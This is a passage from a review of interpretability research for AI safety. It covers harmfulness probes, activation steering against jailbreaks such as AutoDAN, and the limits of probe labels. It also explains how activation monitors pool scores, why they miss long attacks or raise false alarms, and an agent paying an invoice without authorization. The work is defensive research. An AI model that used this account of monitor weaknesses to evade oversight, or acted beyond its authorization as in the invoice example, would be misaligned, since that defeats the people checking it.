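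Suppose the 55 kinds of harm and the harmless set have nothing in common, so that their averages lie in 56 perpendicular directions at equal distances from a central point. Any two of the 55 differences still have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because both subtract the same harmless average, and one direction holds 51% of the energy. Sharing the harmless examples therefore makes unrelated categories look partly aligned. For one direction to hold 95% of the energy, with the directions still perpendicular, the harmless average must lie about 4.3 times as far from the centre as each harmful average.

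A general concept of harm could account for the extra distance, but so could any other consistent difference between CatQA and Alpaca. All 55 CatQA questions that Bhardwaj and colleagues print as examples begin "How can I", while Alpaca has instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". Llorente-Saguer noticed that the prompts in AdvBench, another collection of harmful prompts, all end in a full stop while Alpaca's almost never do, so a classifier that used only the final punctuation separated the two almost perfectly. A few coordinates with very large values can also make vectors look more alike than they are. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, rescales every coordinate before training a probe so that none dominates just because its values are large.

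Maruyama, Pace and colleagues (2026), in *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, offer evidence on both sides. They computed directions for seven kinds of harm, again with Alpaca as the harmless set, at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B. The directions separated harmful from harmless prompts very well even at the start, when the model's weights were random and it could not have had any concept of harm. Part of the pattern of similarities among the seven was already there as well. These results must come from the texts themselves. On the other hand, the seven directions never merged into one, and the direction for privacy violations stayed well apart from the rest. A shared harmless set evidently doesn't force every category onto a single line. (They had a thousand prompts per category, which gives much steadier averages than ten.)

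The study could have used a better control. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) used GPT-4 to rewrite CatQA's questions with as few changes as possible to make them harmless. Training each probe against the harmless versions of its own ten questions would have removed both the common μ₀ and most of the difference in phrasing.

Soyeon Park, Jeong and colleagues used matched pairs of this kind in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026). One pair consists of a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation and the same request with heirloom tomatoes instead. They computed a harm vector for each of CatQA's 11 main categories, using 100 pairs per category. They also computed a general vector from a mixture of categories and subtracted from each category's vector its component along the general vector.

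They then added what was left for each category to the activations of harmless instructions and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainder for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points. Remainders for several other categories barely changed that share, and the ranking of categories was nearly the same in all three models tested. The experiment shows that these components can affect the model's answers, but not how much they do so at their natural size, because the researchers scaled every remainder to a fixed fraction of the general vector's length. The result is still a good reason not to discard the last 5% of the energy as noise.

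*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, presented in 2026, provides independent support for a common component. Its experiments deleted weights instead of training probes, and found that generating harmful content depends on a compact set of weights that serves many types of harm. Refusal could also be part of what the directions share, since a chatbot tends to refuse all these questions and none of the harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the direction for harmfulness can differ between kinds of risk, whereas the direction for refusal changes less. The models probably share some representation across kinds of harm, but the 95% figure is a poor measure of it because the choice of harmless prompts could account for much of the alignment.

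### Removing the subspace and steering along it

McNair Shah and colleagues next tested whether the directions affect behaviour. They intervened at the five layers whose probes did best on new data, and used a safety classifier to judge the answers to JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests.

Ablation raised the share of safe answers only slightly. In Llama's attention results, the share rose from 89% to 91%. In the residual stream, it rose to 94% when the whole subspace was removed and to 92% when only the dominant direction was removed. In Qwen, the first of the same two removals raised the share from 92% to 94%, and the second left it at 92%. With 100 requests, a gain of two points is two answers, which chance could easily produce.

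Removing this subspace made the models' answers slightly safer, if anything. If the models needed it to recognize and refuse harmful requests, their answers should have become less safe. Either refusal in these models depends on something else, or the untouched layers rebuilt what the researchers had removed.

Steering in the dominant direction worked much better, at least in Llama's attention results. It greatly reduced harmful answers on JailbreakBench with no significant change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Stronger steering eliminated harmful answers but slightly lowered the MMLU score. Shah et al. also tested steering against AutoDAN, an attack that improves a jailbreak prompt over many rounds by a process modelled on natural selection. On 200 harmful requests sampled from AdvBench, steering cut the attack's success rate from 0.94 to 0.5.

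This did not carry over to other settings. When the researchers steered in Llama's residual stream, the share of safe answers peaked at about 92% but fluctuated with steering strength and did not consistently improve. In Qwen, steering reduced harmful answers on JailbreakBench without hurting MMLU, but AutoDAN succeeded every time with or without it. McNair Shah and colleagues suggest that the models may differ because Llama has a stronger concept of harmfulness. A developer would have to run the attack on a new model to know whether the method protects it.

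MMLU also doesn't measure the most important side effect here, which is refusing harmless requests. A model can do this and still answer multiple-choice questions about history as well as before. Zou and colleagues' harmfulness steering had this effect on Vicuna, and no knowledge test would have revealed it. The claim of little performance loss in Llama therefore applies to knowledge and is only weak evidence about over-refusal.

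### From 55 directions to an audit

Shah et al. conclude that subspaces like this one give the community practical tools to "audit and harden" future models. The steering results are some evidence that these subspaces can help harden models. An audit would have to reveal something about a particular model, for instance that it recognizes requests about weapons but not about scams. Probes that nearly coincide can't reveal this, because a request that scores high on one will tend to score high on the rest.

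Information about harm is not confined to the one dominant direction. McNair Shah and colleagues removed the original probes' directions from the activations and trained replacement probes on the remainder. The replacements averaged 0.87 accuracy in Llama, compared with 0.90 for the originals. In Qwen the average stayed at about 0.89, and the replacement probes again largely aligned with one another. The low effective rank therefore describes the probes that training happens to find. An examiner who deleted the dominant direction and saw the original probes fail might conclude that the model no longer recognized harm, even though another direction would have worked almost as well.

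How much information remains after such a deletion also depends on how researchers read the activations. Llorente-Saguer ran a similar test on four small chatbots, measuring the chance that a fitted direction ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one. Before the deletion, that chance was close to 100% both when he took the largest value of each coordinate over all the tokens and when he used the last token. With a new direction fitted after the deletion, it averaged 60% for the largest values and 78% for the last token.

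McNair Shah and colleagues also examined which individual words triggered the probes. Some results made sense, such as high scores on the manipulative phrases in a fake job offer, but others did not. Among the replacement probes, the strongest trigger for employment scams at layer 24 was "Paul", and for racial hate at layer 28 it was "thriller". Some harmless sentences scored high because of a single alarming word. "Weapon" received 0.92 in a sentence about a chef sharpening kitchen knives, and "threat" received 0.85 in a weather report. An auditor using these scores would need to read the flagged texts before drawing any conclusion.

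An experiment in the study's appendix comes closer to an audit. The team steered the model in random directions while keeping the length of each activation constant, then trained probes to tell steered activations from normal ones. The probes were very accurate except near the last layers. They also detected the harmfulness steering from the main experiments, and did so better when the steering was stronger. An examiner with white-box access might use such a probe to check whether someone is altering a model's activations as it runs.

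The study gives the most support to one of the four premises behind the case for reading and changing concepts, that changing activations can change behaviour with tolerable side effects. However, this support comes only from one model's attention results and leaves out over-refusal. The study also gives some support to the claim that researchers can find safety-relevant concepts, subject to the doubts about the harmless examples. It did not test whether activations reveal more than a model's output does, because it did not compare the probes with the model's own judgement of the requests or with a filter that reads the text. The results on HarmBench and on Qwen count against the claim that the methods keep working on new inputs and new models. None of the experiments involved a model that was trying to deceive its examiners.

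## Whether a direction stands for the concept it is named after

The researcher who labels the examples also names the concept direction. The probe finds a direction that reflects some consistent difference between the two groups of examples, which may not be the difference the researcher had in mind. McNair Shah and colleagues' 55 harmfulness probes did much worse on other collections of prompts, so they may well have learned something narrower than harm.

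### How a probe can succeed for the wrong reason

Often a probe detects a feature that merely accompanies the concept. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives the example of a probe meant to read the position of the robot's target. If the target in the training data was always a red mug, the probe may have learned to locate red mugs. It would then pass tests on similar scenes but fail when the robot has to reach for something else. Similarly, a harmfulness probe could learn to detect the "How can I" at the start of CatQA's example questions instead of harmfulness.

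Small datasets make such errors more likely. With only 20 prompts, a linear probe in thousands of dimensions can fit almost any labels, and many different directions will fit the correct ones. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compared two ways of computing directions for the kinds of failure Llama-3.1-8B shows on medical questions. The directions differed considerably but classified the failures about equally well, with 51.2% and 51.5% accuracy, compared with about a third for guessing.

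A probe can also correctly read information that the model hardly uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model, instructed to deceive, answered "True" or "False" to factual statements. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. They ranked the features twice, once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

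Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the contrast was weaker, with changes of 12%, 8.5% and 1% respectively. The features specific to the probe therefore have some influence on the answer, but a high rank for the probe is a poor guide to how much influence a feature has.

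### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe has merely memorized its training data. They trained probes to name the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo. For comparison, they made up a control task in which every word in the vocabulary received one of 45 tags at random. "Dog" might get tag 12, and would keep it in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by memorizing which tag belongs to which word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

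selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The neural network probe scored slightly higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it could learn almost any set of tags, so its score is weak evidence about ELMo. The best layer also depends on the measure used, since probes are more accurate on the first layer but more selective on the second, perhaps because they can identify the word itself more easily in the first.

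Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. Some activations evidently make memorization easier than others.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still recommends control tasks, and researchers who classify whole prompts usually build them by shuffling the labels. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a linear readout for ten kinds of harm scored 0.937 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.497 for shuffled labels. It was trained only on harmful prompts, so it avoided the shared harmless examples that could have made the 55 directions look alike. However, the score was already 0.903 at the model's first block, so much of the signal probably comes from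 the words in the prompts. Shuffling cannot reveal this, because it breaks the labels' link to the words as well as to the meaning.

A better control removes only the concept and preserves the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success from activations at different points in a model's written reasoning. A probe could do this partly by detecting how far along the reasoning was. The study shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, so the control could still use that shortcut. The real probes still beat the control by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

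In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) paired prejudiced statements with their denials, then replaced "not" with the meaningless "ttt" as a control for negation. Of the 16 models tested, those whose activations had consistently distinguished harmful statements from safe ones did worse after the swap. This suggests that the original result depended on the negation and not just on an extra word.

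### Choosing a layer

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, used selectivity to ask where in a model a probe can best read the meaning of words. They probed ten models for 58 properties of words that psychologists measure (psycholinguistic features), such as how pleasant or concrete a word seems, how often it occurs and how quickly people recognize it. Five of the models were encoders like BERT, which represent a text without continuing it, and five were decoders, the type used in chatbots.

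Each word vector came from one of three methods:

- The model processed the word alone.
- It processed the word in the sentence "What is the meaning of the word …?"
- It processed 50 sentences from the web containing the word, and the researchers averaged the results.

A linear probe predicted the human scores from the vectors at every layer. Tikhomirova and Wulff measured its success by R², the share of the variation in the scores it explained on words outside its training set. They then subtracted the R² of a probe trained on shuffled scores.

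By selectivity, the final layer was never the best for any feature in any model. In the decoders, the last fifth of the layers contained fewer than 1% of the best layers by either selectivity or plain R². In the encoders, it contained 7% by selectivity but 30% by plain R². The evidence against late layers is therefore much stronger for decoders, which include chatbots, than for encoders. Some of the difference may come from the selectivity measure itself. It subtracts the R² on shuffled scores, which was negative, going as low as −0.58, so a layer can gain selectivity because its probe does especially badly on noise.

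The layers that appeared to hold meaning also depended on whether the model processed words alone or in context. For words alone, the best layers tended to come later and stand out more. With context, selectivity was higher for every feature and stayed at 80–90% of its peak through much of the network. This choice of method mattered about as much as the choice of model. Across models, however, probes worked best in earlier layers for properties such as word frequency, and in later layers for pleasantness and concreteness.

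An auditor should therefore compare layers instead of using the final one by default or copying one from a study that extracted its activations differently. It is safer to compare them on activations from texts like those the model will handle, and to report the chosen layer's performance on a separate set of examples. If performance is nearly flat across the middle of the network, choosing a layer a few places from the best one will reduce performance only slightly. The study covers only single English words, though, and its results may not carry over to whole requests. For example, Saglam and colleagues' guardrail worked well on final-layer activations.

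An auditor who wants to intervene at a layer should choose it by measuring the effect of intervening there. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) picked the layer where removing a harmfulness direction most reduced refusals: layer 15 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Circles, cones and curved surfaces

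Sometimes no single line represents the concept at any layer, and a linear probe may not reveal this. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle. Suppose they are evenly spaced and the circle has radius 1. Along the direction from the centre to Wednesday, Wednesday scores 1, Tuesday and Thursday score 0.62, and the other days score less. A threshold of 0.8 therefore picks out Wednesday perfectly. The same is true of every other day, so a researcher could train seven perfect linear probes without noticing the circle.

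Steering would reveal whether a straight direction captures the days of the week. If a model represents the days as points on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43), the halfway point on a straight line between them is (0.05, 0.22). This is near the centre of the circle, far from where any day normally lies. A path along the circle passes Tuesday and Wednesday.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared two paths between days of the week in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with points along the curve or along a straight line between two days. The most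 probable answer moved through the days in order along the curve. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

The experiment gave similar results for months, letters and ages. Averaged over the four tasks, the straight path moved the model's answers 2.8 times as far from their normal pattern as the curved path did. Wurgaft and colleagues also started from the answers, searching for activations that would make them change in the natural order. The paths they found were closer to the fitted curve than a straight line was. This is good evidence that the curve matters for the model's answers, at least for concepts with a known order, though it is harder to know what curve to fit for honesty or harm.

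Some concepts need a surface with two coordinates. When Wurgaft et al. gave the model long sequences of words generated by moving around an invented grid, its activations formed a curved sheet on which the two coordinates could be changed separately. The prompt can also change a familiar shape. *Context Is King* (2026) reports that a prompt rule that conflicts with the usual order of the days pulls their arrangement towards the new order. A map of a concept made with one kind of prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

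The directions that control refusal may form a cone, which is the set of all sums a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … where d₁, d₂ and so on are directions and no coefficient is negative. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that infinitely many directions within such cones can control whether a model refuses. A researcher who finds one refusal direction therefore has no grounds for calling it the only one.

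The boundary between two groups can also be curved. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, saw such a boundary when they plotted activations for jailbreaks and harmless prompts. They also state a theorem that completely erasing a nonlinear concept distorts the activations at least as much as replacing them all with their average. The theorem is false as stated. If an activation had two independent coordinates and only the first depended on harm, setting the first to its average would erase the concept with less distortion than averaging both. Still, removing a single direction may leave nonlinear traces of a concept behind.

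Recent findings differ on how common curved concepts are. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) calls them ubiquitous in language models and gives examples such as temperature and colour. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) concludes that purely linear descriptions are often inadequate, though it tested only numerical tasks. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, November 2026) reports that straight components carry most of the content researchers can interpret.

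The test relies on how an activation moves when a concept's strength changes slightly. If the concept lies on a straight line from the origin, the activation moves along that line. If it lies on a circle around the origin, the activation moves at right angles to its current position. Projecting an activation onto the directions in which it can change slightly therefore keeps the straight components and removes the circular ones. In a small network trained on two tasks, this projection preserved performance on the task that used straight components and reduced performance on the circular one, a form of clock arithmetic, to chance.

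Mackey and colleagues then applied the projection to three language models. The straight components contained most of what they could read with the J-lens, a tool that translates an activation into the words it tends to make more likely, except in tasks already known to involve curves. But the J-lens is a linear method, so it may favour straight components. A line is still a reasonable first guess for most concepts, but an auditor should check for a curve when the concept has a natural order or cycle.

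### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests can mix recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. Zhao and colleagues separated the two in 2025, finding harmfulness in activations at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal in activations at the chat template tokens that follow it.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that the cosine similarity between these directions in Llama-3.1-8B was highest around layer 12 and near zero in the late layers. They found the same pattern in five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) measured how a multilingual model's activations changed when it refused. That change had a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 with the harmfulness axis at every layer.

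Because the axes are separate, a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. Aziz and colleagues tested three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in widely used languages such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in languages with little training text, such as Khmer and Yoruba. A harmfulness direction computed from the first group of languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the second, usually with a score above 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. But the harmful requests in the second group had lower values along this direction than their English equivalents, which may partly explain why the models refused fewer of them.

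*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows how much these angles depend on how they are measured. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction at the instruction and the refusal direction at a later position was 0.16. When both directions were computed at the instruction, it was 0.977. Reblitz-Richardson discounts the second figure because the two directions came from overlapping sets of examples, which almost guaranteed that they would agree.

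He also warns that a right angle between two directions does not prove they are independent, and ran a causal test on OLMo-3. He swapped parts of the activations between matched requests and measured the effect on refusal and on moral judgement. A 16-dimensional moral subspace accounted for 66% of the effect on judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Refusal seemed to depend on a narrow signal of harm, though the difference was not statistically clear with 42 pairs of requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal depended on broad moral content about as much as judgement did. The two axes may be separate in many models, but the relationship between them may vary from model to model.

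### When the model's categories differ from ours

Researchers have given different names to directions computed by the same subtraction. Aziz and colleagues subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones at the final token and called the result a harmfulness direction. Chua and colleagues did the same subtraction at the token after the instruction and called the result a refusal direction. Both names are defensible because the two sets of prompts differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses them.

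The model may not even have a category that matches the label. With the Othello probes, low accuracy was a sign that "black" and "white" were the wrong categories. If a probe is accurate despite a poorly chosen label, researchers have no reason to look for a better one.

Suppose a researcher computes an "evil" direction from answers a model wrote while playing a villain. Those answers are probably gloomy and theatrical as well as malicious. If the model groups them under something like menace, the direction may flag a sad poem and miss a swindler's cheerful message. Adding the direction may still produce evil answers, because a menacing character often says evil things.

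The label on Tiwari and colleagues' truth features is doubtful. Removing 16 features that both the probe and the model relied on changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, without improving accuracy. The features seem to push the model towards answering "True" rather than represent what is true.

### How far causal tests and new data help

The usual reply to these doubts is that researchers can test a direction on unfamiliar data and intervene on it. Both tests are worth running. Unfamiliar data would immediately reveal the flaw in the red-mug probe. Aziz and colleagues tested their classifiers on two other safety datasets and averaged each classifier's accuracy on harmful and harmless requests. The best classifier for Gemma scored 93% and 90% on the two datasets, while the best for Llama scored only 77% and 71%. The original test set alone could not have shown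 that directions found by the same method would transfer much better in Gemma than in Llama.

Their interventions also suggest that the direction affects refusal. Removing it in widely used languages cut refusals of harmful requests to almost zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models. Adding it in less common languages restored many refusals, though the models still failed to refuse some harmful requests.

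A direction that works well for detecting a concept may not work well for steering the model, and vice versa. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment while holding the side effects of steering constant. The best direction for detecting the concept differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering worked better with directions closer to the simple difference between the two groups' averages.

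A failed intervention is hard to interpret. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout recovered the truth perfectly, but small pushes along its direction produced no orderly change in the model's answers. The model had given no truthful answers in that setting before the intervention, so the experiment could detect only an increase in truthful answers. If removing a direction has no effect, that also proves little, because replacement probes like those of McNair Shah and colleagues may still find the concept. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this objection in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

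Even a successful intervention shows only that the direction influences the output. To find out whether the "evil" direction stands for evil or for gloom, the most likely alternative, a researcher would need texts that are evil and gloomy, evil and cheerful, kind and gloomy, and kind and cheerful. If a story about a cheerful swindler scores high on the direction and a sad but kind poem scores low, gloom is no longer a plausible explanation. The researcher would then have to repeat the test for theatricality and any other plausible alternative. Such tests can rule out only the alternatives that researchers have thought of, so an auditor should report which ones were tested along with the name of the direction.

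## Monitoring a model's output through its internal states

Most monitors that read activations are linear probes. They score the activation at each token along a direction, combine the scores into one number for the whole text and raise an alarm if that number passes a threshold. Some check only the user's request, while others also check the answer as the model writes it. A monitor can be useful even when nobody is sure exactly what its direction represents, provided its alarms are right often enough on the texts it is used on.

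### From an activation to an alarm

For an activation h, the probe computes a weighted sum z and converts it into a number p between 0 and 1:

z = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training on labelled examples adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for harmful texts and close to 0 for harmless ones. A z of 2 gives a p of 0.88, a z of 0 gives 0.5 and a z of −2 gives 0.12. The value of p depends on how common harmful texts were in the training data. If half of the training examples were harmful, a request with a p of 0.88 has only about a 0.07% chance of being harmful in traffic where one request in 10,000 is harmful. Developers therefore treat p as a score rather than a probability and choose the threshold separately.

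A common threshold is the one that flags 1% of harmless texts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) instead chose the threshold that minimized a weighted sum of errors. They gave flagging ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missing an attack, because attacks are rare. They gave less weight to flagging a harmless question about cybersecurity than to missing an attack.

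An alarm can block the answer or start a slower check. It can also send the case to a human reviewer, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in its *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring. The alarm's threshold should depend on which response it triggers, since an unnecessary check does much less harm than an unnecessarily blocked answer.

The developer also has to choose a layer. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, looked for the layer where safe and unsafe texts separate best and put a linear classifier there. They tested this approach in 16 languages besides English. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, fitted a probe at every layer of the small open model Qwen3-4B. The best probe was at layer 22 of 36, but the one at the final layer was only about two points worse. Other developers avoid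 the choice by joining the activations from all layers into one long vector, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. About 1.4% of the attacks in a collection of jailbreaks succeeded against their probe, and more succeeded against probes that read fewer layers.

### Pooling over tokens

A text of a thousand tokens gives a thousand activations, and the monitor has to pool them into one score. The simplest method uses only the last token's activation. Another averages the scores of all tokens. An attention probe computes a weighted average and learns to give relevant tokens more weight. A rolling probe averages the scores within a short window that slides along the text, and keeps the highest average.

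Suppose that the ten tokens of a harmful request each have a z of 4, and every other token in a document has a z of −2. Suppose also that the attention probe gives each harmful token 148 times the weight of a harmless one. The pooled scores, converted to p, are then:

| Pooling method | 1,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Attention | 0.83 | 0.12 |
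| Highest average of ten consecutive tokens | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The plain average fails to detect the request in either document. Attention detects it in the shorter one, but in the longer one a million harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones, even when each harmful token gets much more weight. The rolling window gives the same score regardless of document length. Taking the highest single token score would too, but then one stray high score would be enough to cause a false alarm, and stray scores are more likely in a long text. A window of ten with one stray 4 and nine scores of −2 averages only −1.4.

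Kramár and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes only on short texts, except where noted in the table, and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which ordinary code surrounded the harmful request.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
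|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long texts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% |

The averaging probe missed only 13.7% of short attacks, so testing only on short texts would not have revealed its problem with long ones. Training on long texts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The rolling attention probe did nearly as well without that expense.

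Training a monitor to score an answer as the model writes it poses a further difficulty, because the training labels describe whole conversations. Two conversations may begin identically and only one turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared beginning towards 0.5, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues solved this by weighting each token's error in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's average output over the last 16 tokens. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless then have little influence on training, while confident false alarms have a large influence. This suits a system that stops the answer after a single alarm.

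### Why a probe is cheap

Since the model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds only a weighted sum of them. Cunningham and colleagues count the operations for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A probe on all layers needs one multiplication and one addition per number, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

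The saving is smaller when the monitor reads the activations of a different model. Jiao and Anderson ran Qwen3-4B over records of what other AI systems had done and applied their probe to Qwen's activations, which took 40 milliseconds per record. Two guard models (models trained to label content as safe or unsafe) took 53 and 215 milliseconds because they also write out a verdict. A probe on a separate model can monitor a system whose own activations are inaccessible, such as GPT-4o, but it can't detect anything that system represents internally and leaves out of the record.

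### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 95% of harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are right, or about one in 106. In general,

share of alarms that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

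where π is the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of those that the monitor catches and f its false-alarm rate. Catching every harmful request would barely help, since one alarm in 101 would then be right. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would make nearly half of them right, but few monitors can do this and still catch most attacks.

A more practical solution is to run a second check, which takes more compute, on every request that raises an alarm. Suppose this check is a classifier that confirms 90% of the harmful requests it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. About 86 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones remain, so nearly half of the final alarms are correct. The classifier runs on only 1% of the traffic, but the system now misses 14 harmful requests instead of five.

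This calculation is probably optimistic. The harmless requests that the probe wrongly flagged are likely to be difficult cases, such as a student's question about computer viruses, and the classifier may wrongly flag them too. If it did so for 10% of them, only about one in 13 final alarms would be correct. The second check therefore helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which is a reason to combine a probe with a classifier.

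Many studies report only the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This measure doesn't involve a threshold, and it can be high even for a monitor that performs poorly in use. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), monitors reached an AUROC of 0.957 on one benchmark and 0.935 on another. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, they detected only 64% and 72% of the cases they were meant to catch.

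The same study points out that when a model acts as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps, the monitor can raise a false alarm at every step. With a 1% rate per step and independent errors, 39% of harmless 50-step tasks would set off at least one alarm. Setting the threshold on whole tasks avoids this problem but requires many harmless tasks, and one benchmark in the study had only 23. A monitor that raised no false alarms on 23 tasks could still have a true false-alarm rate of 12%, and the study rightly does not count the observed zero as a success.

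### Harmful actions and disguised requests

An agent can do harm without writing anything that sounds harmful. In an example from Jiao and Anderson, a user asks an agent to review an invoice and the agent pays it. The payment goes to the right company for the right amount, but the user never authorized it. To study unsafe tool use, they collected pairs of trajectories, which are full records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. The two trajectories in each pair had identical messages and the same final action, and differed only in the description of the tool the agent called.

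The output scores of three guard models identified the unsafe trajectory in a pair no better than chance, but a direction in the guards' activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. Accuracy fell to near chance when the researchers edited the description of a tool the agent never called instead of one it did call, so the direction is unlikely to have merely reflected the edit. The direction was also almost orthogonal to the one for openly harmful content, so a monitor trained only on harmful requests could miss an agent that misuses its tools.

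Jiao and Anderson then trained monitors on six collections of trajectories. They measured success by macro-F1, the average of separate scores for the safe and unsafe classes that each account for missed cases and false alarms. They also tested monitors on each collection after training them only on the other five.

| Monitor | Trained on all six | Tested on a collection left out of training |
|---|---|---|
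| Best guard model, as released | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Linear probe on Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Probe combining several layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |

The guard model received no extra training in either column. Most of the probes' large lead in the first column evidently came from training on similar data. The lead shrank to a few points on unfamiliar collections, where a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.3, below the guard model. The activations contain useful information about unsafe actions, but a probe still has to learn what counts as unsafe in each new setting.

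Sentinel, a detector for disguised harmful requests, also combines several layers. Liu, He and colleagues describe it in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). They trained a small neural network, or probe, on the last-token activation at each layer, discarded layers whose probes gave nearly the same information, and combined the rest with logistic regression. They used several layers because an attack that disguises a request at one layer may leave traces at another.

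Liu and colleagues tested Sentinel on seven open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It missed half as many harmful prompts as the models' own refusals did. Its accuracy under attack stayed above 94%, while that of ordinary content filters fell below 70%. Sentinel adds about 50 milliseconds per request. The researchers conclude that many jailbreaks succeed even though the model's middle layers still carry signs of harm, which agrees with what Zou and colleagues found in Vicuna in 2023. But the accuracy figures do not show how many of the errors were false alarms. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, a detector that wrongly flagged 6% of harmless requests would raise about 600 false alarms for each harmful request.

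### Probes in Gemini and Claude

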